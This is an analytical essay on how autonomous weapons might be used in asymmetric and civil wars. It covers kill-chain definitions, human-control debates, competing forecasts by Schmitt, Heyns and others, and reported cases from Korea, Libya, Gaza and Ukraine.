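# How autonomous weapons would be used in asymmetric and civil conflicts

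## What are autonomous weapons, and what makes a conflict asymmetric or civil?

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. It can be a drone, a boat, a vehicle or a fixed gun. Most wars are not fought between major powers. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) cites a count of 118 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2004, only seven of them between states. In the rest, at least one side was usually an irregular force, which is an armed group other than a state's regular army, such as insurgents, a militia or an armed gang. Governments have debated autonomous weapons internationally for more than a decade, but people still usually picture them in a war between major powers, attacking tanks, ships and radars.

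An armed drone is an uncrewed weapon, which means only that nobody is aboard. Finding out who or what picks its targets requires following a single attack from beginning to end.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to striking it the "kill chain". Writers divide it into different numbers of steps. In the six-step version used here, a human or machine has to search an area, identify what is there, select a particular person or object, approve the attack, carry out the strike and assess the result.

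| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Targeting software | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person | Software | Weapon |
| Identify | Person | Person | Software, with or without a human check | Weapon |
| Select | Person | Person | Software suggests, person decides | Weapon |
| Approve | Person | Person | Person | Nobody, for the particular target |
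| Strike | Person steers or fires | Software steers the last stretch | Any weapon, crewed or not | Weapon |
| Assess | Person | Person | Person or software | Person, if anyone is watching |

Suppose an army is hunting a mortar crew that drives around in a pickup truck. With a remotely piloted weapon, people make every judgement. A pilot some distance away watches video on a screen, notices the truck, decides that the tube in the back is a mortar, gets permission if the rules require it, and flies the drone into the truck or fires a missile at it.

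Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon only over the last stretch, to a target a person has already chosen. It helps against jamming, which blocks a drone's satellite navigation or its radio link to the pilot, because the drone can do without the link once the pilot has marked the target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 worked this way. It is an American loitering munition, a single-use drone that circles an area and then dives on a target. According to Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the software could keep chasing a selected target after the link failed, but operators did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive.

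At the other end of the chain, targeting software suggests people, vehicles or buildings to attack and leaves the order to a person. An ordinary piloted jet may then carry out the attack. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, illustrates the process with a fictional story. Algorithms that scan satellite images have flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which a program translates as containing the words "launching soon". The software matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man named Christo. Based on his online contacts, calls and movements, it rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the file and does not speak the dialect, and the translator is off duty. The analyst looks at only part of the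 evidence before confirming. Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technologies in the story. The story shows how a person can approve an attack while contributing almost nothing to the decision, but because it is fiction, it cannot show how often real analysts do this.

People choose the kind of target an autonomous weapon will attack and where, but nobody reviews the specific target before the weapon attacks it. For example, an army gives a drone a description (a pickup with a mortar in the back), an area to search and a time limit. The drone then finds and attacks a truck that matches the description.

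Engineers could build such weapons well before the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their emissions and dives on them, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the American definition. Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it is unclear whether any army has used it autonomously. Radars are also unusually easy to identify because of their emissions, whereas a man who fired a mortar this morning and is now at home emits no comparable signal.

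The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive defines an operator as a person (Sari, *Target Selection by AWS*, 2026), so a second machine could not fill the role. The definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (quoted by the news site DefenseScoop in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

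A Group of Governmental Experts is drafting a parallel definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular arms. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) covers weapons able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human operator set the parameters of the target, so the army's description of the pickup would not exclude its drone. The wording is not final. The 2025 draft also covers weapons used in ways that injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone, but at a later session Israel's delegate welcomed the added words "with lethal force", according to a United Nations transcript. In November 2026 the talks ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

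Delegates spent two years on whether the word "identify" belongs in the text but, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, have given remarkably little attention to what "select" means. Yet selection is what separates an autonomous weapon from everything else in the table. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones now hunt for single tanks across the area, it is doubtful that a person selected those tanks, and unclear who would answer for a mistake. The same problem would arise with a band of fighters who scatter into a village, and they would be harder to recognize than tanks.

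### What "a human in the loop" can mean

No American rule requires a human to stay "in the loop" when a weapon attacks, Michael Horowitz writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), though officials and commentators often cite one. The US directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances.

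Even when a human really is in the loop, the phrase covers very different degrees of control. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives a pistol as an example of an in-the-loop weapon, since it does nothing until somebody pulls the trigger. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition, which at least 16 states had acquired, and report that manufacturers promise a human in the loop for most loitering munitions. In practice, this means that the system designates targets and an operator authorises the strikes, watches over a data link and can call a strike off. A soldier can therefore be in the loop by studying a street for an hour and choosing one man to target, or by pressing a button to approve a target that software has chosen. Bode and Watts suspect that human control over loitering munitions is becoming "more nominal than meaningful", but they stress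 that public sources reveal little about how crews work.

How long a person has to decide on an attack matters as much as whether a person triggers it. Ruben Stewart, an adviser on new technologies of warfare at the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote in 2025 that AI can shorten the kill chain from minutes to seconds. At that speed, Stewart argues, software meant to support a human decision ends up replacing it.

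A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can act alone, and may step in to stop it, while a human "out of the loop" does neither. These categories are not clearly separated. A commander can switch off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area, which suggests a human on the loop, but *Warfare* classifies the gun as out-of-the-loop because it selects and attacks targets by itself. The same entry calls on-the-loop weapons semi-autonomous, whereas Just Security uses that term for in-the-loop weapons. Asking who selected the target, and how long they had to look at it, is more informative than using these labels.

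The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how its owners use it. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. That policy keeps a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. An outsider who watched the drone dive or examined its wreckage would struggle to tell which way it had been used.

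### Asymmetric and civil conflicts

In an asymmetric conflict, one side is far stronger in conventional arms and the other avoids open battle, relying on ambushes, bombs and escape. A civil conflict is organised armed violence inside one state, between its government and armed groups or among such groups. Conflicts are often both, but not always. The American Civil War was mostly not asymmetric, because two large uniformed armies did most of the fighting. A foreign army of occupation can fight an asymmetric war that is not a civil one.

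Scholars of civil war tend to use a narrower definition. Kalyvas defines a civil war as armed combat within a recognised sovereign entity between parties "subject to a common authority at the outset of the hostilities". This includes most revolutions and insurgencies, and even most resistance wars against foreign occupiers. It excludes riots, crime and low-level banditry because these do not seriously threaten anyone's sovereignty. A government's campaign against heavily armed gangs can therefore be a civil conflict in the broad sense without meeting this narrower definition.

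Official labels don't help classify conflicts. Insurgents like "civil war" because it gives them standing, and governments prefer "emergency", "troubles" or "terrorism". In 1942 the German occupation authorities in the Soviet Union ordered that "bandit" replace "partisan", for what they called psychological reasons.

Counterinsurgency is a government's or occupier's effort to defeat an insurgency and control the population the insurgents live among. The need to control the population sets it apart from fighting at a front line, where an army wants to destroy the opposing army and take ground. A counterinsurgent also needs villagers to pay taxes, obey officials and, most importantly, give information about the insurgents.

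### The information problem

When two uniformed armies fight, soldiers identify the enemy in large part by which side of the front line people are on, along with their uniforms and vehicles. Civilians may be there too, and mistakes happen, but a gunner mostly worries about range, ammunition and enemy fire.

Irregular war has no front line. Kalyvas divides a country at war with insurgents into zones. In some, the government's troops and administrators move safely by day and night; in others, the insurgents always keep them out. Between these lie contested zones, where the army may hold a village by day and the guerrillas may visit it at night. Fighters, spies and informers hide among everyone else there, and Kalyvas calls the difficulty of telling them apart the "identification problem". An American officer on patrol in an Afghan village, who had to work out which residents were hostile, described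 it this way: "Two out of 10 people here hate you and want to kill you."

This is why a great advantage in arms can achieve so little. By a CIA estimate that Kalyvas cites, fewer than one in a hundred of the nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to any contact with insurgents. Some of those patrols surely had other purposes, and the guerrillas were good at avoiding them, but the patrols did not lack firepower. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas, or some $100,000 for each. When a journalist asked an Indian officer in Kashmir why the government needed half a million men there if so few militants remained, the officer replied that nobody knew who the militants were.

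Kalyvas gives two reasons why insurgents are hard to identify. First, they refuse to be only fighters. A Pakistani officer in Bangladesh complained that a rebel could throw his sten gun into a field and start working like an innocent farmer. Second, the people around them do not point them out, whether from sympathy, from fear, or because they do not know who the insurgents are either. Many people are also hard to classify. Kalyvas counts everyone who is not a full-time member of an armed group as a civilian, including part-time helpers, while the law of war has its own test for whom an army may attack.

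Kalyvas concludes that in a civil war people's conduct is a poor guide to their loyalty, because they have strong reasons to fake loyalty to whoever is watching. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a farmer might sit through a Communist rally at midnight, looking as outraged as expected, and vote in a government election the next morning. The village Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-Communists. Both reports could have been accurate about behaviour, but neither showed what the farmer wanted.

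Insurgents also struggle to identify their enemies, since any neighbour may be an informer. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action. Good intelligence can therefore cancel most of what guerrillas gain from mobility and surprise.

An army without such intelligence can still use force, but less precisely. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources than picking out individuals, and that it is most likely where one side is far stronger and information is scarce. But it is counterproductive under common conditions, and most armed groups and governments eventually turn to selective violence. For that they need names, which come largely from neighbours with their own reasons for talking or keeping quiet.

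## Where did analysts expect autonomous weapons to be used first?

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set off much of the public argument over banning autonomous weapons. Several armed forces already owned weapons that could fire by themselves. The Phalanx gun on American warships automatically detects and shoots at incoming missiles. Israel's Iron Dome can do the same while a person supervises, and it was destroying rockets from Gaza the month the report was published. Human Rights Watch was worried about weapons that would select people as targets, and did not propose to ban defences built to stop incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Analysts disagreed about which people autonomous weapons would be used against first.

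Some analysts expected militaries to use autonomous weapons first where there are few civilians, such as at sea, in deserts and along fortified borders, because machines cannot tell civilians from fighters in a crowd. Others expected the first targets to be insurgents and civilians, because they cannot shoot back, jam the weapon or cause political trouble for its owner. Few of these analysts made explicit predictions. Most were arguing about the law or a ban, so readers have to infer their forecasts from the reasons they gave.

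### The case for empty places

Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the United States Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in reply to Human Rights Watch. They argued that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful if it is used where there are no civilians. Their examples are attacks on tanks in a remote part of the desert and attacks by warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. They compared such a weapon to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at a city but could lawfully be fired at troops in open desert.

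It would be unlawful to use a weapon that cannot tell army trucks from civilian cars on a road they share. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would have to tell fighters from civilians, or the weapon itself would be unlawful. A weapon designed for empty places would need only something to keep it there, such as a short range or a programmed boundary, and arguably a time limit, since few places stay empty for long. The same reasoning applies to fortified borders, because someone crossing a strip between two fences is unlikely to be a passer-by. South Korea was already developing autonomous armed vehicles to patrol the zone that separates it from the North.

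Schmitt and Thurnher also considered what a weapon should do in cases of doubt. Its software could estimate the chance that a figure is a fighter, lowering the estimate for a child-sized figure and raising it if the figure launches a missile. The weapon would hold fire if the doubt exceeded a limit that people had set beforehand. That limit would be higher on a "hot" battlefield than in a calmer place. This is a problem for counterinsurgency, because a village that the army patrols by day is calm most of the time. The army would have to demand the most certainty there, even though Kalyvas found that in such places even the neighbours may not know who the fighters are.

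The law also requires an attacker to choose, among the means available, the one likely to do the least harm to civilians, as long as the attacker gives up no military advantage by doing so. Analysts wrote that an army therefore may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job as well, with less harm to civilians and no great risk to its operator. An army fighting insurgents who can neither jam drones nor shoot them down can usually use remotely piloted ones, so the law leaves the least room for autonomous weapons in these conflicts.

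Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who spoke on ethical restraints for autonomous weapons at an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), came to a similar conclusion. He thinks machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but he proposed confining them to narrow missions alongside soldiers, in intense wars between states rather than in counterinsurgency.

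Armies also have a purely military reason to keep autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgencies. They would be sending their least adaptable weapon into their most confusing environment, among the people whose help they need. Because insurgents wear civilian clothes, a weapon that uses transponders to avoid shooting the army's own troops might still be unable to tell a guerrilla from a farmer. Defenders of the weapons sometimes argue that no army will adopt a machine that shoots its own troops, and that a machine able to recognise its own side's uniforms can also recognise civilian clothes. This is a fair point only about wars between uniformed armies.

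All of this describes an attacker who cares about the law, or at least about the villagers. Schmitt and Thurnher showed where such an army could start using autonomous weapons, but the first army to use them may be less scrupulous.

### The case for weak opponents

Human Rights Watch agreed that autonomous weapons would be bad at telling soldiers from civilians, "especially in contemporary combat environments", where fighters often wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct. But it also warned that emotionless robots could help dictators crack down on their own people "without fear the troops would turn on them". A dictator who needs a weapon that will fire on a crowd may not care that it can't tell fighters from civilians.

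Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made the fullest version of this argument in 2013. Because states had used armed drones to kill suspected terrorists, sometimes in countries where there was no recognised war, he saw reason to believe that they would want autonomous weapons for targeted killing too. Autonomous weapons would have an advantage over drones, since they could strike in places with no communication lines.

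Heyns also thought the politics favoured such use. A government that risks no soldiers has less to explain to its voters, and the decision to use force may become largely a financial or diplomatic one. Supporters of uncrewed weapons often present them as a cheaper substitute for ground troops. Heyns replied that if the public would not support a ground invasion, the real alternative may be to use no force. He called robots pitted against people on foot "the ultimate asymmetrical situation", but thought the weaker side could still respond. With no soldiers within reach, it might attack the civilians of the country that sent the robots.

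Heyns expected states to use these weapons in irregular war, even though he considered it the hardest setting for them. He thought a machine that only returns fire might meet the legal standard on a traditional battlefield, but might well fail if it had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

Targeted killing also makes the machine's task simpler, because the software only has to match a man to a photograph, not determine whether he is a fighter. Writers on both sides of the debate foresaw machines being used to hunt named individuals. Schmitt and Thurnher, who disagreed with Human Rights Watch on most other points, expected engineers to develop software that could recognise specified people for autonomous strikes. It is debatable whether such a machine would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, since a commander has already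 selected the victim and the software only has to find him. It would not solve the identification problem either, because somebody would still have to put the right name on the list.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons. He was more concerned about weapons that attack people than about those that attack military vehicles and installations, because the latter are much more likely to be used on military targets. His main example is a tiny drone with a bullet and the components of a smartphone, which he estimated a factory might make for $100. If half of the drones failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. This is a rough estimate for a weapon that did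 not exist, and it leaves out any defences the victims might have.

Aguirre thought that people would be more willing to use such drones than other weapons of mass destruction. The drones would leave buildings standing, and their owners could select victims by uniform, language or ethnic group, which would help them justify the killing to themselves. He also argued that autonomous drones lower all the usual obstacles to killing someone: technical difficulty, physical danger, fear of being caught and moral aversion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made much the same case, most visibly in *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which swarms of small drones kill politicians and students.

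Much of this argument applies to drones in general. Someone who wants to kill one person will usually do better by piloting the drone, which is simpler and more reliable than trusting software to find the victim. Autonomy starts to matter when the attacker has more drones than pilots, or when the victim has a jammer, which some heads of state travel with but villagers do not. The argument is therefore stronger for massacres than for single assassinations. Aguirre saw greater dangers than attacks on the weak. He was probably most worried that autonomous weapons would start or escalate a war between major powers by accident.

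### Five factors behind the disagreement

The two groups of analysts agree on most of the facts, including that insurgents are hard to identify and have few means of stopping a drone. They disagree about which facts an attacker will act on, and five facts account for most of that disagreement.

| Factor | War between armies | Civil conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Strong reason for autonomy, because pilots lose their links | Weak reason for the government while insurgents have few jammers |
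| Clutter (civilians and civilian objects near the target) | Little at sea or in deserts, much in towns | Much in most places that matter |
| The attacker's cost of a mistake | High if the weapon hits its own side or a neutral country | High for an army that needs the population's help, low for one that does not |
| Shortage of soldiers | Reason for autonomy, to control many weapons at once | Reason for autonomy, to watch a large territory |
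| Enemy air defence | Reason to send more weapons than crews can fly | Usually weak, so slow piloted drones survive |

Schmitt and Thurnher, as well as Heyns, gave jamming of the pilot's link as a reason why armies would remove human control. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, also emphasised lost communications and the need for speed in *Army of None* (2018). Both reasons apply mainly to fighting a capable army. For example, a pilot who might be too slow to stop a missile can usually follow a man planting a roadside bomb.

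In most insurgencies the government has the jammers, so the rebels may have more reason than the army to want a drone that needs no pilot, if they can get one. A foreign backer can also bring modern jammers into a civil war, and drones over a poor country may then face jamming like that on the front line between two armies.

People who expected autonomous weapons to be used against weak opponents correctly noted that insurgents rarely shoot down aircraft. This explains why a government would use drones against them, but does little to explain why it would let the drones choose their own targets. Weak air defences favour remotely piloted weapons, because a slow drone can circle above a village for hours while its pilot studies possible targets. Against strong air defences, an attacker expects to lose many drones and may want to send more at once than it has crews to fly, which is a reason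 to make them autonomous. Heyns's point about politics has the same weakness, since a remotely piloted drone already keeps its owner's soldiers out of danger.

A shortage of soldiers is a reason for autonomy in both kinds of war. Schmitt and Thurnher cited an estimate that a single Predator, a large remotely piloted American drone, needs at least fifty-five people to operate it. A government trying to watch thousands of villages would need a great many crews. This is probably the best practical argument for autonomy in a counterinsurgency, although soldiers in a village also talk to people and learn names, which a drone cannot do. Human Rights Watch was concerned with a shortage of willing soldiers, where a ruler has plenty of troops but doubts that they would fire on their neighbours.

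The last two factors, clutter and the harm a mistake does to the attacker, have to be considered together. Clutter makes mistakes more likely, but it restrains only an attacker who suffers from them. An army that depends on informers suffers badly when it kills the wrong man, because his relatives stop talking or join the rebels. A government that wants to empty a district of its people may suffer almost no harm, at least until outsiders find out. An intervening power falls somewhere in between, depending on its press, its courts and its allies.

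Kalyvas argues that strong but poorly informed armies tend towards indiscriminate violence, which often backfires. His argument gives some support to both forecasts, because an army might use autonomous weapons carelessly early in a war and withdraw them after the killings had made it enemies.

An army that tries to avoid killing civilians would probably use autonomous weapons first against another army, because of jamming, air defence and clutter. Only the shortage of soldiers favours using them first against insurgents. An attacker who does not mind killing civilians can ignore the clutter, but he still needs a reason beyond an easy target to stop using pilots.

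### What each forecast predicts

If analysts are right that autonomous weapons will be used first in places with few civilians, the first attacks will probably be on ships, radars and armoured vehicles, or on people in closed military zones. Attacks on people elsewhere will probably come later, with tight limits on area and time. In civil conflicts, governments will probably keep using remotely piloted drones and have a person choose the targets, even after they own weapons that can select targets autonomously.

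If autonomous weapons are first used against weak opponents, as forecast, the stronger side is likely to use them early on to attack people in places with little air defence and few journalists. Some of the victims are likely to be named individuals far from any recognised battlefield. The attackers are likely to include governments that face few consequences for killing the wrong person, and they are unlikely to wait for machines that can reliably recognise a fighter.

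Heavy use of piloted drones against insurgents would not favour either forecast, because both predict it. The public record is also likely to be lopsided, because manufacturers have good reason to advertise drones that find tanks on their own, while governments have good reason to say that a pilot chose the target when an autonomous drone attacks someone in a market. A lack of confirmed autonomous attacks on civilians is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than a lack of confirmed autonomous attacks on ships.

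An autonomous attack where a pilot could have kept control would be the best evidence of why armies use autonomous weapons in civil conflicts. If armies let weapons choose targets only where jamming or distance has cut the pilot's link to the weapon, their reason is the same as in a war between major powers, even when the targets are insurgents. Armies that let weapons choose targets despite a good signal are probably trying to use fewer crews, or do not much care whom the weapon hits.

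## Where have weapons chosen their own targets so far?

By late 2026, writers who said autonomous weapons had already killed people could point to two attacks, both in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, names only these two. A 2020 attack in Libya is better known than either and is the most prominent case from a civil war, but it is uncertain whether the weapon chose its targets or killed anyone.

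Most of the evidence concerns what a weapon was able to do. There is much less about what it did on the day.

| Case | Main source | What people chose | What the machine may have chosen | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean border guns | Manufacturer, press | Probably every target | Nothing, as far as outsiders know | None known |
| Gaza border guns | Israeli army, press | Every target | Nothing, as far as outsiders know | Yes, when a soldier fired |
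| Libya, March 2020 | UN investigators | Unknown | Retreating troops and convoys | Unknown |
| Gaza, May 2021 | Press | Probably every strike | Where to look | Unknown |
| Near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | A drone maker | An area | Soldiers and a truck | About two soldiers, inferred later |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officials and experts | A petrol station and a type of object | One object at the station | Three civilians |

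### Guns on fortified borders

South Korea's SGR-A1, made by Samsung Techwin, is a fixed gun with cameras that detect people in the zone along the border with North Korea. GIGA (2026), a briefing from a German research institute, lists its autonomy as "unclear", and the company's statements help explain why. In 2007, IEEE Spectrum reported that the gun had an automatic mode, although a Samsung engineer said a person should make the final decision to shoot. In 2010, while the army was testing the guns, a company spokesman said they could not fire automatically at what they detected. Both accounts could be true if the army's guns came without an automatic mode or with it locked.

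This border is the sort of empty place where Schmitt and Thurnher thought a crude weapon could be lawful. But someone crossing it may be trying to surrender. In 2012 a North Korean soldier got over the fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A gun that fired at anything moving might well have killed him.

Israel began installing remotely operated machine guns in armoured turrets along the Gaza fence in about 2008. A soldier in a control room watches the camera feed, decides whether the person near the fence is a threat, and fires. Israeli officers told Defense News in 2007 that they might eventually let the system work without a person. The guns have killed people, but there is no public evidence that Israel has ever let them work that way.

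Two armies with fixed guns, a strip of ground to watch and years of experience apparently both left the firing to a soldier. One reason may be that they lost little by doing so. A gun that never moves can be wired to its control room, and nobody can jam a cable from a distance. One soldier can also watch several guns at once, since most of the time nothing happens.

Some much older weapons can more plausibly be said to have picked their own targets than the border guns. GIGA's list includes the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, an American cluster bomb whose small warheads search for the heat of vehicles and fire at what they find. The United States used it against Iraqi armour in 2003. A Saudi-led coalition later used it in Yemen's civil war, where Human Rights Watch reported injuries to civilians. Such bombs rarely appear in lists of "killer robots", because the aircrew choose a group of vehicles and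 the warheads only pick targets within it, seconds later. By the American definition, that makes the weapon semi-autonomous, provided the crew did select the group. Some of the newer cases involve little more choice by the weapon than this.

### Libya, March 2020

In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east who had been trying to take the capital. Turkey supported the government, and its weapons included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM.

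The claim that the Kargu-2 hunted people by itself comes from a few sentences in a 548-page document, S/2021/229, that the UN's independent Panel of Experts on Libya submitted to the Security Council (*Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*, 2021). The ICRC reprints the passage in a law-of-war teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to the passage, "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The passage names the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons and also mentions "other loitering munitions".

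The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon did the hunting. "Unmanned combat aerial vehicles" are ordinary remotely piloted drones, which Turkey had also supplied. A later sentence, quoted by Middle East Eye (2021), is somewhat stronger evidence that autonomous weapons were used. It describes "continual harassment" of the retreating troops by armed drones "and" lethal autonomous weapons, so the panel probably believed that both kinds took part.

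It is still unclear how the Kargu-2 was operating. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. This is the best evidence for autonomy in the passage, because a person cannot choose the target if the weapon has to find it after launch. But the passage does not describe a particular attack that used this capability. STM's chief executive later denied that such an attack was possible, telling Nikkei Asia that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. The company had an obvious interest in denying this, as it did in its earlier advertising, which promoted the drone's autonomy.

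According to the same press report, the panel did not say whether there were casualties. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* takes the passage to imply that soldiers probably died. That is a fair guess about an attack with explosives on a retreating army, but the piloted drones may have killed some or all of them.

Later accounts left out much of this uncertainty. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quoted the report as saying that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The ellipsis omits a mention of piloted drones and the word "or". The group then stated as fact that autonomous weapons had been used. Axios was more careful and wrote "if confirmed", and nobody has publicly confirmed their use since.

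By 2020, a foreign backer had brought a weapon advertised as autonomous into Libya's civil war, but the evidence that the weapon chose whom to attack there is weak.

### Gaza, May 2021

New Scientist reported in 2021 that Israel had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters during that May's fighting in Gaza, probably the first use of a drone swarm in combat. The drones in a swarm share information and adjust to one another, so one operator can send the whole group to search an area. The Israeli press later reported that a paratrooper unit had carried out more than thirty missions.

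A swarm can coordinate a search without deciding whom to kill. If the drones divide up a district and one finds a rocket launcher, a soldier can still look at the picture and order the strike, perhaps with a different weapon. Little has been published about that step, and Israel has not described it in detail. If a person approved each strike, the swarm was closer to airborne targeting software than to an autonomous weapon. The case is relevant mainly because Israel was fighting an irregular force with few means of jamming the swarm. The swarm was useful there because it let a few soldiers search a lot of ground.

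### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is the first person involved in an attack to say openly that the machines chose people to kill. He told New Scientist about it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the case became public on 10 June 2026, about two years after the attack. Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the drones flew a preset three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets by itself.

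Nobody could watch or intervene. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). "Everything it sees will be killed." The software chose all the targets within an area that people had selected. If the account is right, the drone meets every current definition of an autonomous weapon.

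The evidence for the deaths is indirect. Operators flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". These flights could not easily establish what had hit them, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that stretch of front. The accounts also do not describe what happened to the other drones. Two soldiers and a truck for ten drones could be a good or a poor result, depending on how many found no target and how many crashed.

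The account also depends entirely on Kokhanovskyy, who has drones to sell. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially does not field autonomous weapons. Kokhanovskyy was describing something his government's rules forbid, which makes outright invention less likely. But officials at the same event said they were discussing with companies whether to relax those rules, which gave everyone present a reason to make the technology sound ready.

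The army does not seem to have repeated the test. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took this to mean that the test had shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. It could equally mean that the software of 2024 was poor, or that the rules prevented another test. If piloted drones could inspect the area afterwards, jamming had not closed it to pilots altogether, which supports the academic's view. Jamming changes from hour to hour, and a drone that only observes can stay higher and further away than one that attacks, so pilots might still have been unable to carry out the attack. But the test was a trial of what the software could do, and pilots might have been able to fly the same mission.

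### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Two years later a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane. The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the team that examined the wreckage.

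In that account, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, it was to pick its exact target with software trained to recognise certain objects, most likely propane tanks. Before reaching the station, it failed to steer round a building, hit a wall and exploded near people taking shelter.

The Russian news site Meduza, in *NYT* (2026), sets out the evidence that no person was steering:

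- The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Inside the wreckage were Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
- A module was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials say it held pictures of the terrain, for finding the way, and code that showed which types of object the drone had learned to attack.

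Of these findings, only the code bears directly on whether the drone chose a target, and the public knows about the code from officials of Ukraine, a party to the war. The missing antenna and radio silence show that nobody was flying the drone, but a drone that flies to a set of coordinates also needs no antenna. The terrain pictures show only how it navigated, and cruise missiles have navigated by comparing the ground below them with stored images for decades. Nvidia identified its product from photographs, which confirms the hardware but not the software.

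The photographs were also of other drones. Officials showed reporters two that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says Russia had been testing these drones over the city since May, so the drone that killed the three people probably worked much like the others. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

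As Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected the petrol station, so the software only had to choose among the objects there. If the American definition applied, a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific group of targets that an operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous, like the cluster bomb. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer quotes, described the drone as merely "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality". The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar were far more autonomous, if they worked as Kokhanovskyy described.

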